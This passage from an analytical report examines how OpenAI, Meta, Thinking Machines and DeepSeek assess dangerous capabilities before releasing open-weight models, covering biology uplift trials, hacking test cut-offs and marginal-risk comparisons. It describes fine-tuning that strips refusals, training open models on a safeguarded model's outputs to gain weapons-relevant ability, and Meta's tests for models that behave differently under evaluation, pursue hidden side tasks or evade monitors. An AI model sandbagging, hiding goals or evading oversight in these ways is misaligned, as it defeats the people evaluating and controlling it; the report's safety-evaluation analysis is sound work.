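- OpenAI added training material that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, using o3 to insert mistakes into laboratory procedures.
- OpenAI published more about refusals, repeated attempts and the attacker it had in mind.

The sixth urgent request was for clear criteria for calling a model High, and METR considers it only partly met.

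The two organisations' accounts of how many recommendations OpenAI adopted don't quite match. METR says that OpenAI's model card reports 9 of METR's 17, but METR's own table lists 8 (five on elicitation, two on additional tests and one request for information). The partly met request might account for the difference. A simpler explanation may be that the 9 came from a different count. The published model card has no separate count for METR, but it says that OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones. The discrepancy makes little difference to the estimate itself.

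OpenAI rejected a more important recommendation from a reviewer it does not name, who wanted it to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria for High because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, saying that it gave a unique signal and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. ProtocolQA was the only existing biology test on which o3 had fallen short of the experts. Without it, OpenAI would have found it much harder to explain why o3, and therefore a model about as capable as o3, was below High.

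### Thresholds that outsiders can't check

When METR first asked for clear criteria, OpenAI said it uses a holistic process that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. OpenAI did not mention its "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry until METR raised the issue again after the paper came out. It did not show METR the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

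Pre-registration means writing down in advance what result would count as crossing a threshold, which stops people from changing the threshold once they have seen the results. Outsiders get that assurance only if they can see the record or someone they trust has seen it. OpenAI may well have fixed its thresholds beforehand and kept to them, but nobody outside the company can confirm this from what it has published.

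The secrecy also makes the scores harder to interpret. The tuned model's 28.2% on ProtocolQA would be far below the threshold if that were the expert baseline of 54%, even allowing for chance and a good deal of under-elicitation, but it would be too close to a threshold of 35% to be reassuring.

The classification also depends on how OpenAI combines the tests. Because of its results on the Gryphon questions, the tuned gpt-oss would be High if the rule required expert performance on any one test, but below High if it required expert performance on all of them. OpenAI gives the 36.4% expert score on TroubleshootingBench as an indicative threshold, but that alone doesn't show how it combines the tests.

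It is reasonable to leave room for judgement, since a developer may discover that a test was faulty or that a model has an unexpected weakness. The developer can still publish its thresholds and its reasons for departing from them. METR would ideally like developers to publish fixed thresholds and keep them unchanged for each new model. It accepts that this is difficult when tests change, and suggests as a compromise that developers share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. Meta has published numerical cut-offs.

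### The company that means no harm

METR points out that the review left out actors with more resources than the attacker OpenAI defined. It gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Even if the start-up meant no harm, a malicious novice could download them.

Such a company could overcome several limits of OpenAI's study. It might have years of its own laboratory records, staff who could write and check training examples, and a commercial reason to spend more than a few million dollars. It would also be trying to improve the model's ability to troubleshoot experiments, the skill on which the tuned gpt-oss fell furthest short of the expert baselines. The experiments by Wallace and colleagues don't show what an effort on this scale would produce.

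If the original developer wants to know what its weights make possible, it has to consider users like the start-up too. The start-up may have no safety framework and no idea that it needs one, though one could argue that it should answer for its own release, since it would be easier to identify than an anonymous attacker and could run its own tests before publishing. Casper and colleagues add that different people in different countries often modify an open model in several rounds, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the final version.

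### How the estimate ages

Published weights stay the same, but the tools and training methods that people can use with them keep improving. The olympiad result appeared about two months after OpenAI released gpt-oss. An estimate of the model's programming ability based on ordinary testing in August would have been well short of what people could get from it by October.

Better AI models can also help people improve older ones. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), researchers trained four open-weight models on harmless-looking output from a stronger hosted model. The open models got substantially closer to the stronger model's performance on tasks related to chemical weapons, and the researchers expect the effect to grow. So a hosted model's output may make an open model more dangerous even if safeguards stop the hosted model from ever answering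 a harmful question.

It is unclear how much gpt-oss would gain from this. The four models in that experiment were older, and the model they were catching up with was also far from today's best. But OpenAI also used a stronger model, o3, to prepare some of the biology training material, and someone repeating the exercise now could use a much better model than o3.

Nobody has a good way to predict how quickly such estimates go out of date. Casper and colleagues say that researchers poorly understand "capability overhangs" in open models, where fairly simple changes could bring out abilities well beyond those advertised. Researchers have also not agreed on which modifications a worst-case test should include, so a developer can't cite an accepted standard to show it has tried enough. Wei and colleagues argue that assessments of hacking agents should account for how attackers can keep improving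 them. For open weights, the developer has to allow for this before release by requiring a comfortable margin between the score and the threshold. OpenAI has not said what margin it required for gpt-oss.

An attacker may have little reason to improve an old model when a better one is available to download. That limits how much it matters if any one estimate becomes outdated, provided the newer model would have been released anyway.

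### When scores overstate the danger

A model can also look more dangerous in evaluations than it is when a real person uses it. The best evidence is a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran from June to August 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals and safety training but no instructions for the procedures. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet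 plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a participant was in.

This comparison is unusually close to the question behind OpenAI's definition of High, because the group without AI had roughly the tools of 2021 and the other group could use o3.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

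AI may have helped with individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on that task. Researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across four of the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

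That interval runs from a moderate decrease to more than a doubling, so the trial can't show that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Still, a very large effect would probably have shown up, and most novices who had the models did not become competent virologists.

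Several things seem to have held the participants back. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and novices may not have known enough to spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less.

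Models of the same generation helped novices far more on written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often did even better alone, which suggests that the novices were not using them to their full potential.

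Together, the two studies suggest that much of the benefit seen in written answers is lost when people try to carry out the experiment. This supports OpenAI's decision to give less weight to the written biology questions than to the troubleshooting tests. However, the studies measured different things, so the difference between 1.4 and 4.16 does not directly show how much written tests overstate the practical benefit.

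Even so, Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and used general-purpose models that were not tuned for the work. Models and users have had time to improve since August 2025. However, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

The results are also not very reassuring about cybersecurity. An AI model can't yet give a novice the manual skill needed for lab work, but it can run commands on a computer by itself, so a hacking test is closer to real hacking than a written biology test is to lab work.

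## How does Meta turn catastrophic outcomes into a release decision?

Meta starts with a short list of catastrophes an AI model might help cause. It works out how each could happen, tests whether a model has the abilities required, and bases its release decision on the results. Meta has also published a numerical cut-off for its hacking tests, whereas OpenAI relies on a holistic judgement and has not published its internal thresholds for biology.

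Meta (2025) set out this method in version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* on February 3, 2025. Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed on April 7, 2026. Meta assessed several of its 2026 models under version 2, but by October it was citing a newer framework with a different name, so version 2 may no longer be in force.

### From a catastrophe to a test

Meta puts an outcome on its list only if it meets four conditions:

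- **Plausible:** Meta can describe how it might come about and simulate at least part of the process.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be devastating, large in scale and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to put it right.

In version 2, Meta judges whether an outcome is new by comparing it with what people could do with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. Under the earlier wording, Meta could have left an outcome off the list because an existing AI model already made it possible. The new baseline resembles OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021. However, Meta still defines an uplift study as one in which the control group can use existing AI models, so version 2 contains two baselines.

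For each outcome, Meta's staff, sometimes with outside experts, write threat scenarios, which describe events that could be enough to bring the outcome about. They then list the abilities a model would need in order to contribute, and choose tests for those abilities. Here is how this works in version 2 for one outcome in cybersecurity and one in biology and chemistry:

| Step | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
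|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI makes it much easier or cheaper to carry out a cyberattack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss | People with low or moderate skill gain access to known medium-impact weapons |
| Threat scenario | AI contributes substantially to breaking into a network with typical defences, for instance to demand a ransom, at much lower cost or in much less time than without frontier AI | A small group gains enough scientific ability to succeed at complex biological or chemical work |
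| Abilities needed | Carrying out a whole intrusion undetected; mapping a network much faster than a professional | PhD-level skill in the relevant speciality; explaining technical material to non-experts |
| Tests | Self-contained hacking challenges, then attacks on networks of several machines | Automated tests, attempts by experts to get dangerous help, and studies with human participants |

The early tests are meant to rule out danger. If a model lacks an ability that a scenario depends on, Meta concludes that the model can't contribute substantially to that scenario. If the model does well, Meta moves on to more realistic and expensive tests.

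This saves a lot of work on weak models, but it depends on Meta identifying the right scenarios and abilities. Meta acknowledges that it can't anticipate every scenario. An attacker could also make up for a missing ability with a human expert or another model, and Meta says only that it may test for such combinations. For security reasons, Meta doesn't publish the full steps of its scenarios, so outsiders can't check whether the tests cover them.

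Version 1.1 also included a biological scenario in which small groups with little skill could consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. Version 2 has no separate scenario for this and instead has one about making low-impact attacks more harmful. The difference could matter because, in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI did not complete the central tasks significantly more often than novices without it. A model that explains the science well might therefore look more dangerous under version 2 than under a test of practical laboratory success. This errs on the side of caution, although the remaining scenario still requires the group to succeed at the work.

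After testing, Meta assigns the model a risk level, usually based on a version without safeguards, so the level reflects what the model could contribute without them. Meta then adds safeguards, tests them, and assesses the remaining, or residual, risk. It can approve the model, ask for more evidence, or require better safeguards.

### How much help is too much?

In version 1.1, Meta mainly asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model. In version 2, it mostly asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to one, which it defines as being a material factor in the outcome.

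The change makes a large difference when several models have similar abilities. Suppose two developers each have a model that could help a small group make a weapon. Under the earlier test, neither model uniquely enables the scenario because the group could use the other one, so both developers could decide that they had not reached the critical level. Under version 2, both models could be material factors.

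| Risk level | Version 1.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate (version 2: "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario. Meta may release it. | The model could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Meta may deploy it. |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not make a scenario possible. Meta does not release it. | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta may deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
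| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and safeguards can't remove the risk. Meta stops development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment would uniquely enable one and safeguards can't remove the risk. Meta may continue development only with adequate safeguards. |

Version 1.1 could be criticised for setting its thresholds too high. One of its cyber outcomes required an AI system to break into a fully patched corporate network with the best available protection, and to automate the whole attack. A model that could only break into poorly defended networks, or that needed some human help, would not have met that description, however much damage it could do. In version 2, the network needs only typical defences, and the model needs only to contribute substantially. But the outcome must now also include large-scale casualties or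 significant financial loss, and Meta gives no figures for either.

Version 1.1 might not have covered some capable models. In the introduction, Meta applied the framework to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but in the definitions it mentioned only models that exceed them. Under the narrower wording, Meta could have released the world's most capable open model without applying the framework, as long as some closed model was better.

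Version 2 covers a model if any of these is true:

- It is likely to be more capable in a catastrophic risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models.
- It is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already judged capable of contributing substantially to a catastrophe without safeguards.
- Meta used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.

Version 1.1 also allowed Meta to lower a model's rating by revising the framework. If a model appeared to be critical, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them as new scenarios and rate the model again, possibly lowering the rating from critical to high. This is partly reasonable, because a model that can do one essential step may be useless to an attacker who can't do the rest. But it also let Meta change the standard after a model had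 crossed it, when Meta had the strongest commercial reason to do so. Version 2 does not include this procedure, although Meta can still revise its scenarios.

Version 2 weakens Meta's response to a dangerous model less than the new wording suggests. "Stop" became "develop with mitigations" and "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations", but even version 1.1 allowed Meta to resume work on a critical model once it had found adequate safeguards. In version 2, Meta promises to continue developing such a model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. However, the summary table in version 2 is looser and allows development if catastrophic risks are within "acceptable levels", which Meta does not define.

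### What counts as an adequate safeguard?

Version 1.1 was vague about safeguards. Meta gave four examples:

- fine-tuning
- filtering for misuse, with procedures for responding to it
- sanctions screening and blocking access from certain places
- releasing a model in stages

It did not say how well any of these had to work. Most would also have little effect on a model with public weights, since users can leave out the filters and pass copies to people in blocked countries.

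Version 2 is more specific, giving an illustrative minimum score on BioTIER for models rated above moderate in biology. BioTIER tests whether models refuse requests that could help someone develop biological weapons. To meet the minimum, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time under ordinary conditions and at least 40% of the time against each method in a typical set of attacks. Meta may set higher requirements for more capable models or riskier deployments, and it promises to report which attacks it tried.

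These numbers make the standard easier to check, but the second one is low. A model could give unsafe answers to 60% of the requests in an attack and still meet it. An attacker with a 60% chance of success on each of two independent attempts would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. Meeting the second number alone seems unlikely to reduce a high risk to moderate, so a convincing case would also need other safeguards.

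Meta has not published a score at which a model becomes high risk in biology either. It plans to compare results with a level of performance that would remove an obstacle for attackers, such as human expert performance. It does not explain how it would combine mixed results like those of gpt-oss.

### Who signs off?

In version 1.1, an unnamed "leadership team" decided whether to release a model. Version 2 gives that responsibility to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. They assign the risk level before safeguards, and either can ask for more testing or better safeguards. One passage lets either of them approve deployment, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, so the Chief AI Officer presumably makes the final decision.

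It is now easier to tell who is accountable, but the two executives who make the decisions work for the company that wants to release the model. Meta's board oversees the company's compliance, and an internal governance team reviews its risk management. Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, but those reports also go to the two executives. Meta involves outside experts where it considers this appropriate and does not need their agreement to go ahead.

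Meta also promises to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release, whether open or closed. These reports should include test results, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, comparisons with similar models and the reasons for the decision. Meta can remove trade secrets, but it should explain what it left out if it can do so safely.

### Loss of control

Version 2 adds a third risk area, loss of control. Meta defines this as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down powerful AI systems, with no feasible way to regain it. Meta considers it too difficult to list every catastrophe that could follow, so it instead looks for failures in two safeguards that would help prevent one: the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in use.

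Meta again starts with simpler tasks. It checks whether a model can reliably complete software work that would take a professional two hours or more, change its performance when it is being evaluated, or pursue a hidden side task without doing its main task noticeably worse. A model that can do any of these goes on to harder tests, such as doing research work typical of a senior Meta engineer or evading a monitoring system.

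Meta also tests whether a model tends to misbehave, because a model will not necessarily use an ability it has. Meta's example limits for more capable models include a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty.

For an open model, these results describe only the version Meta publishes, not the versions other people make from it. Meta notes that loss of control could happen with any kind of deployment, including internal use, but it expects biological and cyber catastrophes to come mainly from people misusing a released model.

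### Testing a model that others can retrain

Version 2 requires more extensive testing if Meta might publish a model's weights or let customers fine-tune a hosted model. In either case, Meta promises to train the model in the dangerous domain to try to find the upper limit of its capabilities. In version 1.1, Meta said it would consider the tools an attacker might add, but it made no comparable promise about training.

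In cybersecurity, the amount of testing depends on how Meta intends to deploy the model:

- For internal use and further development, Meta tests the base model.
- For hosted use, it adds tools and supporting software that could improve the model's performance.
- For open release, it does all of this and also fine-tunes the model.

The same weights can therefore receive different ratings. A model might be rated moderate or lower as a hosted service but high as an open release, because Meta found that it became much better at hacking after more training.

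Meta also promises to let the model work on long tasks until its performance stops improving or it reaches its text limit, and to read the records of its attempts for mistakes that an attacker could easily fix. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss often failed hacking tasks because it used tools clumsily or gave up early, so reading the records could reveal much that a score would miss.

Meta describes its assumed attacker in less detail than OpenAI does. It refers to competent and motivated adversaries, and for open weights it assumes they can continue training the model. It does not specify their budget or how much training its own testers should do. Two teams could both follow the rule and get very different results if one spent a few hours on fine-tuning and the other spent months.

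Meta's assumption about attackers also affects which safeguards it can rely on. For a hosted model, it considers attackers who can send requests and try to trick the model into answering. For an open model, the safeguards must also withstand attackers who can retrain it, so a good refusal score on the published version would not be enough.

If Meta applies this rule strictly, it can publish the weights of a high-risk model only with safeguards that survive retraining, which a later section covers. Otherwise, the model's risk has to be moderate or lower without any safeguards, even after Meta has trained it to be more dangerous.

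### The 75% cut-off

For two of its three cyber outcomes, network intrusion and finding unknown flaws in popular software, Meta starts with "simple" hacking challenges. A simple challenge is self-contained, such as breaking into one vulnerable machine, but not necessarily easy. Cybench, one of Meta's examples, contains 40 professional-level challenges.

If a model scores below 75% pass@10 in every category of these challenges, Meta rates it moderate or lower and does no harder tests. The model works without hints and has ten attempts at each challenge. For a single challenge with independent attempts, the success rate p at the cut-off follows from the pass@k formula:

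1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.75

p = 1 − 0.25^(1/10) ≈ 0.13

A model that succeeds on only 13% of its attempts can reach the cut-off. If the model Meta plans to publish succeeds 10% of the time, its pass@10 is about 65%, which is below the cut-off. If fine-tuning raises its success rate to 15%, its pass@10 becomes about 80%, and Meta has to do the harder tests. Because a gain of five percentage points can change the outcome, it is important that Meta tests open models after fine-tuning and that the fine-tuning is thorough.

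The 13% figure holds only if attempts are independent. Under Wallace and colleagues' correction for similar attempts, with an α of 0.5, ten attempts count as only about three independent ones, so the model needs a success rate of about 35% per attempt to reach the cut-off.

The result also depends on how a model's successes are spread across challenges. A model that always solves 60% of the challenges in a category and never solves the rest has an average pass@10 of 60%, below the cut-off, because extra attempts don't help. Another model that succeeds on 13% of attempts at every challenge would reach the cut-off, even though it is much less reliable overall. Meta's measure therefore gives more weight to breadth than to reliability, which is appropriate when an attacker can retry in private.

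Under Meta's first rule for moving to harder tests, a model that scores 75% or more on pass@10 in any one category is provisionally high risk, and Meta will not deploy it in the proposed way until it completes the harder tests. A model that does not meet the threshold is moderate risk or lower and needs no further testing. The rule's wording is confusing because it refers to a model that "achieves below established thresholds pass@10 ≥ 75%". Read literally, "below" could mean that weak models go on to the harder tests and strong ones do not, but the clauses that follow make the intended meaning clear.

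If a model scores slightly above the cut-off by chance, Meta spends time and money on further testing, but if it scores slightly below, the investigation ends. Meta could therefore fail to run the harder tests on a dangerous model if the set of challenges is small or the fine-tuning leaves out a useful technique. The requirement to look at every category offers some protection, because the investigation ends only if the model scores below 75% in all of them.

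The harder tests are much closer to real attacks. For network intrusion, Meta's example of a high-risk result is completing at least one difficult attack on a corporate-scale network within ten attempts, without setting off alerts from standard defences. For software flaws, the example is working code that exploits a critical flaw in a popular program.

These examples leave some room for judgement. Meta describes its general standard as "reliable and consistent success", but one success in ten attempts is not reliable or consistent. An attack that works but sets off an alert would not count under the network example, although real defenders sometimes miss alerts or respond too late. Meta has not published a numerical cut-off for its third cyber outcome, large-scale fraud.

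### What Meta has released

Meta published version 2 of its framework together with the first preparedness report under it (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the residual risk of Muse Spark, its latest language model at the time, acceptable for use within its Meta AI products. It later assessed a version that uses several AI agents to reason for longer, and concluded in the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* that the risk levels had not changed.

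The next version, Muse Spark 1.1, was rated high risk before safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) rated its loss-of-control risk moderate or lower, so the high rating must have come from cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or both. Meta judged that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower in every area, and released the model. Under version 1.1 of Meta's framework, the model would have been labeled "do not release" until safeguards brought the risk down.

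On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. For those risks at least, the case for open release is straightforward, because Meta does not need to rely on safeguards that users could remove.

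Meta also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026). It released them on October 15 as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes how to run it on two high-end desktop computers.

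Three days earlier, Meta had introduced the more capable Muse Wonder series, which *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as available through Meta's hosted service for developers. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance. Security may well have been a serious concern, but citing it is different from finding that the model had crossed a threshold for open release. Meta has published some weights and kept others private, but it has not clearly attributed any decision to withhold weights to its framework.

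Muse Spark Open is harder to explain. Its predecessor, Muse Spark 1.1, was high risk before safeguards. If version 1.2 was at least as capable in the same areas, it should have been high risk too, and version 2 of Meta's framework would have required safeguards that withstand retraining. Meta reports that it gave the open model additional safety training and that its safeguards are strong. But retraining can undo safety training, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes support for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at release.

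Meta may have found that version 1.2 stayed below high even after hostile training, or it may have had evidence that its safeguards were unusually durable. The standard may also have changed, because Meta assessed Muse Spark Open under its newer *Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework*. In the announcement, Meta says only that the model met the framework's thresholds for release, which could mean either that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that Meta trusts its safeguards.

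Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". In version 2, it had said it would promptly update a preparedness report when it opened a hosted model, but had not promised to do so before publishing the weights. People could therefore download Muse Spark Open and start retraining it before Meta had published the full evaluation.

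## Is it enough that a model adds little to what can already be downloaded?

If a model adds little to what people can already download, that is a good reason to release it, but not a sufficient one. When every developer compares its model with the best existing open one, open models can become dangerous through a series of releases that each add only a little. Even so, developers relied heavily on this comparison in 2026. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab used it to justify releasing its Inkling models in July, and DeepSeek included it in the release policy it published on December 3.

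### The case for judging by what a model adds

Suppose a developer has a model that could give a novice some help with a biological weapon, but anyone has been able to download an equally capable model for months. Keeping the new model private would deprive researchers and businesses of whatever it offers them without taking anything away from attackers. Nobody can recall the existing model, so releasing the new one wouldn't give up a chance to keep the ability out of circulation.

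OpenAI partly used this reasoning for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI put more emphasis on the model's difference from existing technology than it had in earlier releases, because it could do so little after publishing the weights.

A careful developer's model may also be safer for people who use it unmodified. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 78.0% on the adversarial part of a safety test called FORTRESS, compared with 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model. This doesn't protect against an attacker who retrains Inkling, but most users won't retrain it.

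The argument is strong when an equally capable model is already public, but much weaker when a developer only expects a rival to publish one soon. Releasing first then gives attackers the capability earlier and defenders less time to prepare.

The two models also have to be equal in everything that matters to an attacker, including cost. Thinking Machines released Inkling on July 15 and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on July 30. Even when compressed, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised processors. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the smaller model needs 180 gigabytes, which a single high-end processor can provide, and it scores slightly higher than Inkling on several programming tests. Even if a release like this adds no new ability, more people can afford to use the ability that already exists.

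The benefits of release also shrink when an equally capable model is available, because researchers and defenders can download that one too. The new model benefits them only through its differences, such as a lower price, a more permissive licence or easier customisation. Some of those differences would also help attackers, so a developer can't count them only as benefits.

### Which way an unequal comparison errs

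Because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open models it compared it with, gpt-oss looked like a bigger advance than it was.

Suppose a developer's tuned model scores 28% on a test and an untuned rival scores 24%. If the same training would have raised the rival to 27%, the real lead is one point rather than the apparent four. The comparison therefore overstates how much the release adds, which errs on the side of caution. Wallace and colleagues similarly note that because most differences in the setup favoured their model, they could be more confident that any rival that still beat it was more capable.

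The same error is not cautious when the question is how dangerous open models already are, because it understates the danger. If the threshold is 26%, the rival model in this example has already crossed it, but its published score of 24% puts it below. OpenAI did not have the capacity to fine-tune every model in its comparison, and a smaller company would find it even harder.

The bias can also reverse when a later developer reuses published scores. Suppose its new model scores 25% untuned and would score 31% after adversarial fine-tuning, while the first developer's published score of 28% came from a tuned model. Comparing 25% with 28% makes the new model look safely less capable, although it would be more capable if both were tuned. Developers need to compare tuned models with tuned models, or at least tune their own model more thoroughly than the one they compare it with.

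### How small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach a high or critical level of danger without any clear jump. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

Suppose the best open model scores 35% on a biology test, and experts agree that a model would be dangerous at 50%. Over the next year, five developers release models that score 38%, 41%, 44%, 47% and 50%. Each developer compares its model with the previous one and reports that the three-point difference is within the noise. All five reports are correct, but the fifth model has reached the score that experts consider dangerous.

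The size of the test matters here. With 108 questions, the number in ProtocolQA, the approximate 95% margin for the difference between a model that scores 35% and one that scores 50% is

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 108 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 108) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points. (It would be somewhat smaller if the testers took into account that both models answered the same questions.) A gap of three points is far too small to detect, while the full 15 points would stand out. The fifth developer could therefore see the change by comparing its model with the one from a year earlier, but not by comparing it with the one from last month.

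A larger test would solve only part of the problem, because each developer could measure its three points exactly and still call them a small addition. But if the total increase in risk is serious, the five contributions can't all be negligible.

A small difference in test scores can also mean a larger difference in practice. If a novice needs correct advice on each of a procedure's ten steps, and a model is right 90% of the time with independent mistakes, the novice gets through all ten with a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the model is right 93% of the time, the probability is about 48%. In real procedures, people can notice a mistake and try again, but there is still no general reason to expect risk to rise in proportion to a test score.

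A fixed baseline accounts for small advances that add up. OpenAI's definition of High compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so five small advances count as one large one. But a fixed baseline gradually stops describing the choice a developer faces. If the fourth model is already public, withholding the fifth can prevent only the last three points of the increase.

A relative comparison therefore shows what one developer can still prevent by withholding its model. Governments and defenders also need a fixed threshold to tell them when open models as a whole have become dangerous, even if no single developer can reverse it. If developers use only the relative comparison, nobody has to check whether that threshold has been crossed.

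### Inkling

Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling mainly on a comparison with models that could already be downloaded. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of testing.

The company first ran its own tests, which covered weapons and hacking, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages that combined text, images and audio. The Inkling models' results were similar to those of other open models.

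Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release:

- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.
- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, for instance in conversations about suicide or eating disorders.

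Thinking Machines reports that none of them found a meaningful increase in risk over existing open models or, where relevant, meaningfully weaker safeguards. Only FAR.AI's work bears directly on whether Inkling could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. The modified models gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models.

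Thinking Machines describes this as a study of worst-case capabilities, but it was narrower than OpenAI's. The company trained the models to stop refusing, which OpenAI calls making them "helpful-only", but does not report training them to be better at biology or hacking. The extra biology training added little to gpt-oss, so leaving it out may not have mattered much. A browser helped gpt-oss more on one test, and Thinking Machines does not say whether its modified models had a browser.

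The company also published no scores from the study, so outsiders can't see how large the differences were, which open models it used for comparison, or whether it removed those models' refusals too. If it left them unmodified, the comparison was cautious for the same reason OpenAI's was.

The general benchmarks in the model card give some independent support. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8%, while the open model GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. Most of gpt-oss's hacking failures came from general weaknesses at long tasks, so a model this far behind on such tasks would plausibly add little for hackers. The evidence on biology is thinner. Inkling scored a few points below the open model Kimi K2.6 on graduate-level science questions, but those are a poor measure of whether a model can help fix a failed experiment.

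Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, customisability, or ability to handle images and sound would make existing abilities easier to use. OpenAI had counted gpt-oss's inability to process images as a limit on its usefulness in a laboratory, and Inkling doesn't have that limit. But Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Inkling on questions about images, so attackers could already download a model at least as good at reading them.

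Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. That seems reasonable for a model that was clearly behind the best open ones, though outsiders cannot check the most important results. The same reasoning would be a poor precedent for a leading model. The company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier, but it has not yet decided what evidence should allow or stop a wider release.

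### Who else has tested this way?

The Inkling models and gpt-oss are among the very few open models whose developers have reported adversarial fine-tuning. Meta has promised such training too, but had not published the full evaluation when it released Muse Spark Open.

Much of the public evidence on GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from outsiders who tested the model after the Chinese company Zhipu released it in August. Defenders can use such tests as a warning, but the results come too late to affect the decision to release a model.

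### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy makes the relative comparison a formal rule. Its 12-page public summary covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models, then assigns one of three levels.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
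|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The model passes the standard safety assessment. |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | DeepSeek analyses how close the model is to its red lines, applies safeguards, tests the model without guardrails and considers a phased release. The ethics committee must approve. |
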